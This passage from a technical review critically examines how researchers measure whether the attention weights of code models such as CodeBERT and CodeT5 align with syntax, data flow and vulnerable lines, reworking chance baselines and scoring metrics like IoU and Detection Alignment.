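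rᵢ = Σₕ Σⱼ Aₕ,ᵢ,ⱼ

In the paper, Aᵢ,ⱼ is the attention that token *i* puts on token *j*, and the relevance formula sums over *j*. For every token, that sum is 1 per head, or 12 for a layer of 12 heads. All tokens would therefore tie, and a line's relevance would be 12 times its number of tokens. The published scores cannot have come from this formula, because it gives the same result in every layer, while CodeBERT fine-tuned on Big-Vul scores 0.124 with the first layer's attention and 0.094 with the last layer's. Most likely, the program sums over *i*, which gives the attention each token receives, and the subscripts in the paper are in the wrong order.

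In a decoder, early tokens tend to receive more total attention because more tokens can attend to them. Paltenghi and colleagues correct for this by averaging only the weights that a token receives from later tokens.

Pintore and colleagues score each line by adding up the relevance of its tokens, which favours long lines. If a head spread its attention evenly, each token would receive exactly 1, and each line's score would equal its number of tokens. If words are not split into fragments, the five lines of `greet` have 8, 6, 10, 7 and 1 tokens, so line 3, the harmless `printf`, would score highest. Dividing by the number of tokens removes this bias, but a line with a single closing brace can then rank first if heads attend strongly to braces.

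### Scores for pairs of tokens, and the dispute over the threshold

The main scores differ in what they compare and in how much attention is enough to count.

| Score | Compares | Counts as attended |
|---|---|---|
| Share of related pairs (Wan and colleagues) | Pairs of tokens | Weights above 0.3 |
| Precision, recall and F-score (Anand and colleagues) | Pairs of tokens | Weights above 0.05 |
| Top-*k* IoU (Steenhoek and colleagues) | Single tokens | The *k* tokens with the largest weights |
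| Interaction matrix with IoU (Steenhoek and colleagues) | Single tokens | The *k* tokens with the largest matrix entries |
| Detection Alignment (Pintore and colleagues) | Lines | Every line, in proportion to its relevance |

Wan and colleagues calculate each head's precision, which is the share of its weights above 0.3 that join related tokens. They report only heads with at least 100 weights above 0.3 in a sample of 5,000 code snippets. If a head has 200 weights above 0.3 and 120 of them join related tokens, its precision is 0.60. Precision doesn't depend on how many related pairs have weights of 0.3 or less.

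Anand and colleagues therefore add recall, the fraction of all related pairs whose weight is above the threshold. If the code in this example has 3,000 related pairs, recall is 120/3,000, or 0.04. The F-score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which gives 0.075. So a head can have good precision but a very poor F-score.

A high threshold limits recall regardless of the model. Each row of attention weights sums to one, so at most three weights in a row can exceed 0.3. If a token has ten related tokens, at most three of them can count. A threshold of 0.05 raises the limit to 19.

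Anand and colleagues criticise the 0.3 threshold because it discards more than 99.5% of the weights. In their sample of 3,000 Python functions, only 0.14% of CodeBERT's weights and 0.22% of CodeT5's are above 0.3. Their second criticism is that the heads with the best precision often just attend to the next token, which is usually related to the current one in the syntax tree. Of the thresholds they tried, 0.05 gave most heads their highest F-score, so they used it throughout.

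The first criticism is less damaging than it seems, because most attention weights have to be small. In a function of 200 tokens the average weight is 0.005, and a threshold of 0.05 also discards 98.4% of CodeBERT's weights. At that length, 0.14% of the weights is about one for every three or four rows, and together they carry at least 8% of the attention. The criticism about recall holds, however, and Wan and colleagues left the effect of the threshold to future work.

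Wan and colleagues state in a footnote that they exclude adjacent tokens, including the next token. The second criticism therefore applies less to their published scores than to precision in general and to the precision scores that Anand and colleagues computed. These choices affect the conclusions, and the two groups disagree about whether CodeBERT's deeper layers match syntax better or worse than its early ones.

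Shen and colleagues don't use a threshold. For each link in the syntax tree, they check whether the correct token is among the *k* tokens that an attention head weights most heavily, for *k* from 1 to 20. They also test simple rules, such as always choosing the token two places later. On average, the best of these rules beat the best attention heads. Scoring above random tokens is therefore weak evidence that a head captures syntax.

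### Top-*k* overlap and the chance level

Steenhoek and colleagues measure the overlap between B, the set of tokens that program analysis marks, and M, an equally large set of the tokens that the model attends to most. Their score is intersection over union (IoU), the number of tokens in both B and M divided by the number in at least one of them.

Suppose 15 of a function's 60 tokens are marked, and 6 of the model's top 15 tokens are among them. The two sets together contain 15 + 15 − 6 = 24 tokens, so the IoU is 6/24 = 0.25. Precision and recall are both 6/15 = 0.40. IoU is lower than precision and recall unless the overlap is complete or empty, and an IoU of 0.5 requires two thirds of each set to match.

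How good is 0.25? If *p* is the marked share of the tokens, a random choice of the same size gives an IoU of about

p / (2 − p)

Here *p* is 15/60 = 0.25. Fifteen random tokens include 3.75 marked ones on average, and the formula gives a score of 0.25/1.75 = 0.14, slightly below the exact average of 0.146. The model's score of 0.25 is higher, but 15 random tokens would include 6 or more marked ones about 12% of the time. If all 144 heads selected tokens independently and at random, about 17 of them would score at least 0.25 on this function. The best head on a single function may therefore have scored well by chance, so scores have to be averaged over many functions before they mean much.

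| Marked share of tokens | IoU at chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 |
| 25% | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.33 |
| 75% | 0.60 |

Steenhoek and colleagues chose IoU to control for the size of the marked set, but the table shows that it does so only partly. An IoU of 0.20 is four times the chance level if the analysis marks a tenth of the tokens, but well below chance if it marks half. Comparing scores across datasets with different densities of PVS therefore requires subtracting the chance level or reporting it alongside.

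M contains the tokens at both ends of the largest weights in a head's table. If `strcpy` attends to `buf` with a weight of 0.67, both tokens enter M, even if no token attends to `strcpy`. The score therefore mixes tokens that receive attention with tokens that only attend strongly to one other token.

Steenhoek and colleagues apply the same formula to the interaction matrix, which Paltenghi and colleagues designed to compare language models with developers whose eye movements they had recorded. Each entry should indicate how likely the model is to "look at" token *j* soon after token *i*. To compute the version called follow-up attention, Paltenghi and colleagues add up the attention weights across the heads in each layer and list the weights each token receives from all the others. They then compute the cosine similarity between the list for token *i* in one layer and the list for token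 *j* in a neighbouring layer, and sum the results over all pairs of neighbouring layers. Cosine similarity is 1 if the two lists have the same proportions and 0 if no token attends to both *i* and *j*.

The comparison with eye movements is loose, because a transformer layer updates all tokens at once. A large entry means that the same tokens attended to *i* and *j* in neighbouring layers, but information need not have passed between *i* and *j*. Cosine similarity also ignores the size of the weights, so two tokens that each receive a tiny, even share of attention from every other token have a similarity of 1.

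### Detection Alignment

Pintore and colleagues avoid choosing a top *k* by treating attention to a line as a matter of degree. They rescale the relevance of each line to a number rₗ between 0 and 1. The correct answer gₗ is 1 for a vulnerable line and 0 for any other. Detection Alignment (DA) is then the Jaccard index, another name for IoU, with the smaller value on each line in place of the intersection and the larger one in place of the union:

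DA = Σₗ min(rₗ, gₗ) / Σₗ max(rₗ, gₗ)

This example uses the first four lines of `greet`, with line 4 marked and invented totals for the attention each line receives. Rescaling could mean dividing by the largest total, or subtracting the smallest first so that the values run from exactly 0 to 1.

| Line | Attention received | Divided by the largest | Rescaled from 0 to 1 | Marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
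| 1 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 |

With the first rescaling, the smaller values sum to 0.8 and the larger ones to 0.6 + 0.5 + 1.0 + 1 = 3.1, so DA is 0.26, close to the 0.25 that equal attention to all four lines would give. The second rescaling gives 0.6/2.2 = 0.27. Exchanging the totals of lines 3 and 4 puts the vulnerable line first and raises DA to 0.34 with the first rescaling and 0.56 with the second. A correct ranking can thus have a low score, and how low depends on the rescaling, which papers seldom specify.

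DA also falls as functions get longer, because every additional line with some relevance increases the denominator. Pintore and colleagues give the example of a function whose one marked line contains a `strcpy`. That line has a relevance of 0.3538, the larger values sum to 8.3921, and DA is 0.042. If the line had the maximum relevance of 1 and the others were unchanged, DA would still be only 0.12.

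Finally, they assign a DA of 0 to every vulnerable function that the classifier calls safe, so a classifier that misses half of the vulnerable functions can't average more than 0.5, even if it ranks the lines in the rest perfectly. One needs the average over only the detected functions to distinguish poor detection from attention to the wrong lines.

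## Syntax and data flow in the attention of code models

Most comparisons of attention with syntax and data flow use pre-trained models, so their results apply to a fine-tuned classifier only if fine-tuning leaves the attention weights largely unchanged.

### Agreement with the syntax tree

Wan and colleagues compared the attention of pre-trained CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT with the syntax trees of code in Python, Java and PHP. In CodeBERT's best head, in layer 11, 67.25% of the attention weights above 0.3 join tokens with the same parent in the tree, compared with 59% in GraphCodeBERT's best head, in layer 12. They conclude that attention aligns strongly with syntax, especially in the deeper layers, but they do not report what score chance would give, so it is hard to know how strong 67.25% is. *CAT-probing* (2022) instead compares attention with the distance between tokens in the tree, after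 filtering out kinds of token that receive little attention. *Naturalness of Attention* (2023) scales each CodeBERT weight by the vector it multiplies, which improves the alignment overall but not in every layer.

A head can match syntax just because related tokens tend to stand at fixed distances from each other. To check for this, Wan and colleagues measured how much each head's weights vary from one snippet to the next:

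variability = Σ |α − ᾱ| / (2 Σ α)

Here α is the weight from one position to another in a single snippet, and ᾱ is the average of that weight over all snippets. A head that always gives its full weight to the next token has a variability of 0. If a head instead gives its full weight to position 4 in one snippet and to position 7 in another, both averages are 0.5. The four differences from these averages add up to 2 and the weights add up to 2, so the variability is 2/(2 × 2) = 0.5. In CodeBERT, a head in layer 2 mostly attends to the next token, while the attention of the layer 11 head with the best syntax score depends on content.

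This makes position a less likely explanation for the best head, but it doesn't rule out token frequency. A head that always attended to the nearest bracket would also have high variability, because brackets appear in different places. The measure also covers only the first ten tokens of each snippet, which in `greet` are the signature and the first two tokens of line 2.

Wan and colleagues' most convincing evidence comes from another experiment in which they built syntax trees from attention without training anything. They compared how each pair of neighbouring tokens distributes its attention, split the code where the two distributions differed most, and repeated this within each part. Trees built from CodeBERT's attention scored 45.37 F1 against the real Python trees, and those from GraphCodeBERT's scored 51.34. Random trees scored 16.93, and trees that always branch to the right, as Python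 trees tend to, scored 26.36. The attention weights contain considerable information about syntax, though about half the structure in these trees is still wrong.

CodeBERT's vectors encode syntax best in a different layer from the one whose attention best matches it. A probe that predicted distances in the syntax tree from these vectors did best in layer 5, where its predictions correlated at about 0.85 with the true distances.

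### The relations that attention misses

Anand and colleagues looked for syntactic and data-flow relations missing from the attention of models with 110 million to 3.7 billion parameters. They tested the models on Python functions and selected the head with the best F-score in each layer. These heads recovered 30 to 40% of the syntactic relations and about half of the data-flow relations. Anand and colleagues conclude that attention leaves out most relations in the code. But the figures describe only one head per layer, and the other heads may cover different relations, so a whole layer could recover considerably more.

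More specifically, they find that links between keywords and identifiers are largely missing. In one example, the keyword `if` attends to the related keyword `is` but not to the variable `ignore` that the condition tests. With a similar gap in a repaired `greet`, `if` would not attend to `name` in the length check.

The evidence for this comes from graph edit distance. Anand and colleagues treat every attention weight above 0.05 as a link between two tokens and count how many links they would have to add or delete to turn this graph into the syntax graph. When they include identifiers in the syntax graph, the number of changes per token rises by a factor of 1.5 to 2. They infer that attention does not contain the links involving identifiers.

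The inference is a little too strong. If each token is matched with itself, each new link that is already in the attention graph lowers the cost by one, because it no longer has to be deleted, and each new link that is absent raises the cost by one. The total therefore rises whenever attention contains fewer than half of the new links, so attention may still contain some of them when the total rises.

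Information can also reach a token indirectly when a link is missing. In `if (strlen(name) < sizeof buf)`, the `<` could take up information from `name` in one layer and pass it to `if` in the next. Anand and colleagues therefore tested the vectors too, by grouping them into clusters and checking whether the clusters matched the relations. In the last layer of GraphCodeBERT, this method correctly identified 86% of the keywords and identifiers with the same parent and 75% of those without. It was less successful at predicting how far apart they were in the tree, with 79% accuracy for the shortest distance and 49% for the longest. Guessing among the five distances would give 20%, so the vectors contain some of the information that seems to be missing from the weights.

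### Why the two papers disagree about the deeper layers

Wan and colleagues found that attention agrees best with syntax in CodeBERT's last layers. Anand and colleagues found that this agreement declines in the last layers, except in encoder-decoder models. The findings differ mainly because the two studies scored attention heads differently, and both can be true of the same model.

| | Early head | Deep head |
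|---|---|---|
| Weights above 0.3 | 200 | 200 |
| Of these, between related tokens | 60 | 134 |
| **Precision at 0.3** | **30%** | **67%** |
| Weights above 0.05 | 3,000 | 300 |
| Of these, between related tokens | 1,200 | 180 |
| **F-score at 0.05** | **0.40** | **0.11** |

Wan and colleagues would prefer the deep head because its few large weights are mostly on related tokens, while Anand and colleagues would prefer the early head because it covers far more of the relations.

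The difference in how the two studies treat adjacent tokens probably widens the gap. Wan and colleagues exclude them, but Anand and colleagues appear to count them as related. Zhang, Li and Jin (2022) observed in *What does Transformer learn about source code?* that CodeBERT's attention is concentrated on neighbouring tokens in the early layers and spreads to more distant ones in later layers. Counting neighbours would therefore raise the scores of the early layers most.

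Neither result is clearly more relevant to a classifier that reads the last layer's summary vector. A few large weights can strongly influence a vector, but so can many small ones, and both papers leave out the summary token.

### Control flow and data dependence

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models*, went beyond syntax to examine three relations between statements: control flow (one statement can run directly after another), control dependence (a condition determines whether a statement runs) and data dependence (a statement uses a value that another one set). They call an attention head "semantic" for one of these relations if, on average, a statement gives more total weight to the tokens related to it than to all other tokens. They counted these heads in four pre-trained models with 144 heads each. In each cell below, the first number is for Java and the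 second for C and C++.

| Relation | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT | UniXcoder | CodeT5 encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control dependence | 65 / 93 | 71 / 86 | 50 / 44 | 77 / 91 |
| Control flow | 129 / 141 | 136 / 139 | 99 / 82 | 130 / 128 |
| Data dependence | 133 / 115 | 135 / 124 | 23 / 58 | 111 / 120 |

The control-flow test is not very informative about any individual head, because 141 of 144 heads pass it. In most code, the statements that run just before and after a line are also directly above and below it in the file, so a head that attends to nearby text would pass. The test also uses more than 10,000 inputs, so even a very small average difference is statistically significant.

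The number of heads that align with a relation is a poor guide to how well the model encodes it. In Ma and colleagues' own probes, the vectors encode control dependence best of the three relations and control flow worst. Yet control dependence has the fewest semantic heads in CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5.

The overlap between languages is more informative for control dependence because fewer heads pass. In CodeBERT, 63 of the 65 heads that pass on Java also pass on C and C++. If the two sets were unrelated, about 42 would. The same heads therefore seem to serve similar functions in different languages. The overlap for control flow means little because 129 and 141 of the 144 heads pass, so the two sets must share at least 126.

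Ma and colleagues also tested larger models on 100 inputs. They found no heads for control dependence in StarCoder, CodeLlama or CodeT5+'s decoder, but at least 199 of the 384 heads in CodeT5+'s encoder. They suggest that encoders represent the structure of the whole input while decoders mainly represent what is needed to predict the next token, but they did not test this explanation.

### Which tokens receive attention, and how far away they are

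Sharma and Fard (2022) examined kinds of token rather than pairs of related tokens in *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT*. They trained a BERT model from scratch on Java functions. In the first 11 layers, identifiers received the most attention (30 to 45%), followed by separators such as brackets and semicolons. In layer 12, separators received the most. Data types received the least. One reason may be that identifiers and separators are the most common tokens, as Sharma and Fard acknowledge.

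The summary token's average attention weight was at most about 0.10 in code, whereas it can reach 0.6 in English text. Sharma and Fard concluded that the token may be a poor representation of code and tested this on clone detection. They kept CodeBERT's parameters fixed and trained only a classification layer. The F1 score was 0.63 with the summary token's vector and 0.76 with a weighted sum of the identifiers' vectors.

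The experiment shows that the identifiers' vectors contain information that helps to detect clones, though this information could be about how values move through the program or just about the names that programmers choose. It does not show that the summary token is a bad choice in a fine-tuned classifier, because fine-tuning trains the model to collect useful information in that token's vector, and Sharma and Fard deliberately prevented this.

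Li and Tang (2025), in *A Small Leak Sinks All*, measured how far attention reaches in 100 programs from an authorship dataset. The share of attention that goes to tokens at most five positions away, including the token itself, was 0.484 in CodeLlama, 0.325 in CodeBERT and 0.027 in CodeT5. Li and Tang interpret the CodeT5 figure as an overwhelming preference for global context.

The score of 0.027 may instead reflect no preference. The window contains 11 tokens, so a head that spread its attention evenly over an input of about 400 tokens would get the same score. In a decoder such as CodeLlama, an even spread would score higher, about 0.08 at that length, because tokens cannot attend to later ones. The three figures are hard to compare without the chance level for each program.

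Fine-tuned CodeBERT and CodeT5 nevertheless identified authors with similar accuracy, 74.24% and 77.27%. Li and Tang do not specify whether they measured attention before or after fine-tuning. If the difference in attention persists after fine-tuning, two classifiers can do the same task about equally well with very different attention.

### What fine-tuning changes

Anand and colleagues report that fine-tuned models encode code relations worse than pre-trained ones. None of the fine-tuned models they measured was a classifier. One was a CodeT5 trained to summarise code, and another was CodeRL, a larger CodeT5 trained to generate programs with feedback from test cases.

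The fairest test compares each fine-tuned model with the model it came from. Anand and colleagues measured how accurately the distance between a keyword and any other token can be predicted from a model's last layer. Their accuracies average 71% for CodeT5 and 62% for the version trained to summarise. CodeRL and its predecessor both average 64%. On this test, fine-tuning for summarisation weakened the encoding of syntax, but fine-tuning for code generation did not.

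Fine-tuning can also strengthen a link between tokens. Zhang and colleagues trained CodeBERT to summarise Python functions. For each pair of tokens, they took the largest attention weight from any head in the last layer, then used these weights to build the tree of links with the highest total weight. In 1,000 functions, the trees from the fine-tuned model linked `def`, which opens a function, with `return` 122 times, compared with 9 times for the original model. This link may be useful for the task because a summary often describes what a function returns, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this by removing the link.

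To test whether the links from attention contain useful information, researchers gave them to a separate model that looks for places where a programmer used the wrong variable. This model normally receives a graph with 22 kinds of hand-defined link. The links from attention included many of the syntactic and data-flow relations in that graph but few of the control-flow relations.

| Links given to the bug-finding model | Bug located and repaired | Function correctly judged buggy or not |
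|---|---|---|
| Defined by hand | 78.18% | 90.36% |
| Between neighbouring tokens only | 72.12% | 91.99% |
| From CodeBERT's attention | 77.33% | 88.98% |
| From GraphCodeBERT's attention | 77.81% | 90.38% |

The links from attention were almost as good as the hand-made ones for locating and repairing bugs. The plain sequence of tokens worked best for deciding whether a function had a bug, the task closest to vulnerability detection. Attention can therefore contain structural information that is useful for one task without improving a related classification.

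Most direct measurements on classifiers use the model's internal vectors rather than its attention weights. In *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes*, Troshin and Chirkova (2022) fine-tuned PLBART, a 140-million-parameter model, on five tasks. They used probes on its vectors to predict properties such as a token's position in the syntax tree or a data-flow link between two tokens. The models trained for clone detection and defect prediction lost more of this information than those trained to translate, generate or summarise code. Troshin and Chirkova suspect that the classifiers learn shortcuts, meaning features that predict the dataset's labels but are unrelated to the property the labels name.

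That explanation is plausible, especially for a defect dataset with many wrong labels. But most of the probes used Java, and the defect classifier was trained on C, so some of its loss may come from the change of language. This does not apply to the clone detector, which was trained on Java.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient Fine-tuning of Pre-trained Code Models*, had a more reassuring result: fine-tuning changed only the top two layers much, and the basic properties encoded in the lower and middle layers survived. They fine-tuned 12-layer models on five tasks, only one of which, clone detection, was a classification task. For each layer, they calculated the distances between the vectors of different inputs and checked whether the same inputs were close together before and after fine-tuning.

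The two results are compatible if most of the loss occurs near the output, where a classifier's vectors have to separate the labels. In another experiment, Shi and colleagues kept the parameters of the lower layers fixed during fine-tuning. Fixing six to nine layers changed performance only slightly, but fixing ten or more reduced it considerably. When nine layers are fixed, their attention weights on any input are the same as in the pre-trained model. If such a classifier has 12 heads per layer, fine-tuning leaves 108 of its 144 heads unchanged. The agreement of those heads with syntax comes entirely from pre-training and is not evidence that the classification task requires syntax.

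Classifiers for the same task can also differ greatly. *Scaling Laws Behind Code Understanding Model* (2024) probed four models fine-tuned for clone detection. A syntax probe was 90.25% accurate on CodeBERT, 85.85% on CoLSBERT, 74.05% on GraphCodeBERT and only 10.90% on UniXcoder, even though UniXcoder's pre-training included syntax trees. On a probe for invalid types, UniXcoder scored 90.55%, above CodeBERT's 83.20%. There are no matching figures from before fine-tuning, so these results don't show what fine-tuning removed. They do suggest that a clone detector can work without encoding syntax in a form this probe can detect.

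Fewer studies examine attention to syntax in fine-tuned classifiers. *Beyond Self-learned Attention* (Gesi and Ahmed, 2024) compares attention to syntax in correct and incorrect predictions, mainly on filling in missing code but also on clone detection.

### Finding attention patterns automatically

All these studies look in the weights for a relation that researchers already know. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) instead started from the weights. They treated the attention tables of StarCoder2, a family of models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, as images. They trained a vision model to fill in hidden parts of these images and used it to group similar patterns within each head. The groups included diagonal lines, vertical stripes and nested squares. The squares disappeared when the input was random tokens instead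 of Java code.

Katzy and colleagues then tried to predict from the attention patterns whether StarCoder2 would complete a piece of code correctly. They were right 55 to 70% of the time, depending on the kind of completion, compared with 50% for guessing. They also switched off the heads most informative for this prediction. When the largest model had to complete the end of a line, switching off a few of these heads produced a net gain of up to 271 correct answers in 2,000 cases. The model had originally got half of the 2,000 cases wrong, so the gain in ordinary use could be smaller. Switching off many such heads made every originally correct answer wrong, whereas switching off random heads reduced performance gradually.

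This is better evidence than any overlap score that certain heads matter, because it comes from changing the model, but it does not show what those heads contribute. Katzy and colleagues describe their method as a way to find patterns rather than explain them, and they studied code completion, so their results may not apply to classification.

### What agreement with structure means for a classification task

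The importance of syntax and data flow depends on what the classifier is trained to predict. In authorship attribution, a habit of nesting conditions deeply could help identify a programmer, so attention to syntax might reflect a property that is useful for the task. In clone detection, two functions can do the same thing with very different syntax trees, so a classifier that relied on the shape of the tree would miss such pairs.

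In vulnerability detection, code with the same structure can have different labels. Suppose a programmer repairs `greet` by putting one of these two checks in front of the copy:

```c
if (strlen(name) < sizeof buf)     /* safe */
if (strlen(name) <= sizeof buf)    /* still overflows */
```

The second check accepts a 16-character name, which needs 17 bytes with its terminating zero and overflows the buffer by one byte. The safe and vulnerable versions have the same data-flow graph, and their syntax trees differ only in the operator. An attention head that followed the syntax tree and data-flow graph perfectly would have the same alignment score on both versions, so the score could not show whether the classifier distinguishes them.

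Attention that matches program structure can still help researchers decide what to test. If a head reliably links the variables in a length check to the later copy, the classifier can combine information from the two directly. Researchers can then switch off that head, or replace `<` with `<=`, and check whether the class score changes. A missing link is weaker evidence, because the same information can travel through other tokens and layers.

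## Attention of vulnerability classifiers compared with vulnerable code

A vulnerability classifier gives one label to a whole function, so a security analyst still has to find the faulty lines. Researchers first used the classifier's attention weights to rank lines for the analyst to check, and soon also took overlap between attention and faulty code as evidence of what the classifier had learned. The second use needs stronger support, because a ranking can help an analyst even if it doesn't reflect what the classifier relies on.

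### Ranking lines by attention

In *LineVul*, Fu and Tantithamthavorn (2022) fine-tuned CodeBERT on 80% of Big-Vul, used another 10% to choose the best version, and tested it on the rest. The classifier had an F1 score of 0.91 (precision 0.97, recall 0.86), compared with 0.35 for the best of seven earlier detectors. Steenhoek and colleagues used the same model and data split but replaced all whitespace between tokens with single spaces, and got an F1 of only 0.39.

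If LineVul labels a function vulnerable, it adds up each token's attention over the 12 layers, sums these totals for each line, and ranks the lines from highest to lowest. But Pintore and colleagues write that it uses only the first layer. CodeBERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so someone may have confused layers with heads. The classifier is trained without line labels, so any success at finding vulnerable lines is a by-product of learning to label functions.

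Fu and Tantithamthavorn compared this ranking with five attribution methods applied to the same classifier, including integrated gradients, and with CppCheck, a rule-based static analyser. They used the vulnerable functions that the classifier had correctly identified. The attention ranking placed at least one marked line in the top ten for 65% of these functions, compared with 52 to 58% for the attribution methods and 15% for CppCheck. An analyst following the attention ranking would typically read one harmless line before reaching a marked one.

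They also imagined an analyst who reads the most suspicious lines in the whole test set first. To find 20% of the marked lines, this analyst would have to read 0.75% of the code if guided by attention weights, 1.06% if guided by integrated gradients and 13% if guided by CppCheck. The gap between attention and CppCheck is partly due to the classifier having already excluded most of the harmless functions. The attribution methods have the same advantage, so comparing attention with them is fairer.

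### What a random ranking would find

Fu and Tantithamthavorn do not report how well a random ranking would do. Vulnerable functions in Big-Vul have about four marked lines on average, and the median share of marked lines is 7%. If a function has 60 lines and four are marked, ten lines drawn at random include at least one marked line 53% of the time, which is about as good as the attribution methods on the top-ten measure and not far below attention. About 17% of the vulnerable functions have fewer than ten lines, so any ranking of them succeeds if a line is marked.

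The number of harmless lines read before the first marked one is better evidence. In the same 60-line function, a random ranking would average about 11 such lines, while the median for attention is one. Attention therefore favours the marked lines. But a random ranking is a weak baseline, because a line containing only a closing brace is as likely to rank high as any other, and programmers rarely fix a vulnerability by changing a brace.

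Line length could explain part of the success. Summing attention over a line's tokens favours long lines, whereas positive and negative contributions can cancel out in several of the attribution methods. If security fixes tend to change long lines, such as function calls and conditions, ranking lines by length alone would also find many of the changed lines. Fu and Tantithamthavorn don't include this ranking as a baseline.

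They conclude that attention is better than the other methods at locating vulnerable lines, and recommend it for explaining transformer models. The evidence doesn't fully support this recommendation, because a faithful explanation of a classifier that relies on a shortcut would be poor at locating the bug. Attention could score better by highlighting long function calls, even if the classifier hardly used them.

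### Overlap with potentially vulnerable statements and buggy paths

Steenhoek and colleagues studied whether classifiers use the code that causes bugs. They fine-tuned CodeBERT, LineVul, UniXcoder and CodeT5 on each of four datasets, producing 16 classifiers. They then used intersection over union (IoU) to measure how much the tokens most important to each classifier overlap with potentially vulnerable statements (PVS) and, for D2A, with the buggy paths that Infer reports.

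They selected the important tokens in three ways: by averaging the results of four attribution methods (saliency, input times gradient, DeepLift and SHAP), by taking the largest attention weights in each head, and by taking the largest entries of the interaction matrix.

| Analysis | Median IoU with PVS | Median IoU with buggy paths |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution methods | 10–20% | 5% or less |
| Attention weights | 10–20% | below 7% |
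| Interaction matrix | about 10% at most | below 7% |

They conclude that the classifiers align somewhat with PVS but not with buggy paths.

Most individual heads had an average IoU of 20 to 30%, a few were near 15%, and the best reached about 40% on Big-Vul and 50% on D2A. These averages are mostly higher than the median of 10 to 20% per function, although averaging over heads and averaging over functions must give the same overall mean. Both sets of figures can be correct if a minority of functions score much higher than the rest, which would raise the mean above the median. Short functions that consist mostly of marked statements would have this effect, since even random tokens score well there.

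The best heads' scores are probably not due to luck, because each score is an average over many functions. Randomly chosen tokens would reach an IoU of 50% only if the analysis marked two thirds of the code. A head could still score well without representing anything about bugs. For example, a head that attends to operators in any code would overlap with the many PVS that contain arithmetic or pointers.

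### Are these scores above chance?

Steenhoek and colleagues report how many PVS each dataset contains, but not a random baseline. The counts presumably refer to marked tokens, since few functions are long enough to contain over 100 such statements. In the table below, the averages for all functions weight the two groups by their shares in each dataset. The chance level is p/(2 − p), where p is the share of tokens that are marked, assuming every function has 300 tokens.

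| Dataset | PVS per vulnerable function | PVS per non-vulnerable function | Average for all functions | IoU at chance with 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2A | 111.1 | 111.4 | 111 | 0.23 |
| Devign | 103.6 | 85.8 | 94 | 0.19 |
| Big-Vul | 146.2 | 50.3 | 56 | 0.10 |
| ReVeal | 85.5 | 27.4 | 33 | 0.06 |

If functions had 500 tokens, the chance levels would be 13%, 10%, 6% and 3%. The measured medians of 10 to 20% could therefore be well above chance or, on D2A and Devign, at or below it. The result for the interaction matrix is even more doubtful because its medians are about 10% at most. Without the functions' lengths, the medians can't show whether the classifiers favour, ignore or avoid potentially vulnerable statements.

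The very low scores on buggy paths are also hard to interpret, because the IoU expected by chance depends on how much of the code the paths cover, which Steenhoek and colleagues do not report. Random tokens reach an IoU of 7% when a path covers about 13% of a function's tokens. If a typical path covered three of 40 lines of similar length, chance would be about 4%, and a median of 5% would be slightly better than chance. It is therefore too strong to say that the models failed to align with the paths at all.

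### Does alignment rise with accuracy?

Steenhoek and colleagues also found that better-performing models align better with PVS. If this holds, it would suggest that classifiers detect more bugs when they use the right code. But the evidence comes mostly from comparing the same model across datasets. Most models aligned better on the datasets where they had higher F1 scores. The datasets also differ in their marks and in the proportion of vulnerable functions, and both affect the comparison.

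| Dataset | Lowest F1 of the four models | Highest F1 of the four models | F1 from calling every function vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| D2A | 57.2 (UniXcoder) | 68.2 (LineVul) | 69.6 |
| Devign | 54.2 (LineVul) | 58.8 (CodeT5) | 62.6 |
| Big-Vul | 39.5 (LineVul) | 40.7 (CodeBERT) | 10.9 |
| ReVeal | 40.5 (UniXcoder) | 42.9 (LineVul) | 17.9 |

F1 is a poor measure for comparing performance across these datasets, as the last column shows. On D2A and Devign, the classifiers score 1 to 12 points lower than a rule that calls every function vulnerable, but on Big-Vul and ReVeal they score 23 to 30 points higher. Alignment is highest on D2A and Devign, where the classifiers have learned least about the label by this comparison.

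Denser marking could account for much of the trend. D2A and Devign have more PVS per function, so at equal function lengths, randomly chosen tokens would also align better with PVS in those datasets. But density alone doesn't explain why Big-Vul had the lowest alignment, since ReVeal has the fewest PVS. Differences in function length may explain this exception. The PVS averages may also include functions without any PVS, which Steenhoek and colleagues excluded when they measured alignment. If ReVeal has many such functions, its remaining functions have more PVS than its average suggests.

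Comparing models fine-tuned on the same dataset would be fairer, because the marks and the proportion of vulnerable functions stay the same. On Big-Vul, the four F1 scores are within 1.2 points of each other, which is too close for a useful comparison. On D2A, they range from 57.19 to 68.22, yet Steenhoek and colleagues saw no clear difference between the models in how well their attributions matched the buggy paths.

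### Nine classifiers tested on Big-Vul

Pintore and colleagues fine-tuned CodeBERT, LineVul and CodeT5-small (six encoder and six decoder layers) on each of three datasets. They tested all nine classifiers on the same Big-Vul test set of 18,864 functions. They excluded one, LineVul trained on PrimeVul, because it performed too poorly.

Four methods measured the relevance of each line: first-layer attention, last-layer attention, integrated gradients and AttnLRP, which distributes the classifier's output backwards through the network to the input tokens. The last four columns of the table give Detection Alignment (DA), which is 1 for a perfect match.

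| Trained on | Model | F1 | First layer | Last layer | AttnLRP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | CodeBERT | 0.40 | 0.124 | 0.094 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| Big-Vul | LineVul | 0.91 | 0.121 | 0.099 | 0.085 | 0.096 |
| Big-Vul | CodeT5 | 0.93 | 0.122 | 0.112 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| Devign | CodeBERT | 0.13 | 0.118 | 0.101 | 0.109 | 0.105 |
| Devign | LineVul | 0.11 | 0.128 | 0.091 | 0.116 | 0.112 |
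| Devign | CodeT5 | 0.10 | 0.134 | 0.092 | 0.131 | 0.138 |
| PrimeVul | CodeBERT | 0.17 | 0.00004 | 0.00004 | 0.00002 | 0.0001 |
| PrimeVul | CodeT5 | 0.29 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.006 |

Pintore and colleagues conclude that most correct warnings come from lines that are not vulnerable. LineVul and CodeT5 seem to support this when trained on Big-Vul, with F1 scores above 0.9 but a DA of only about 0.1.

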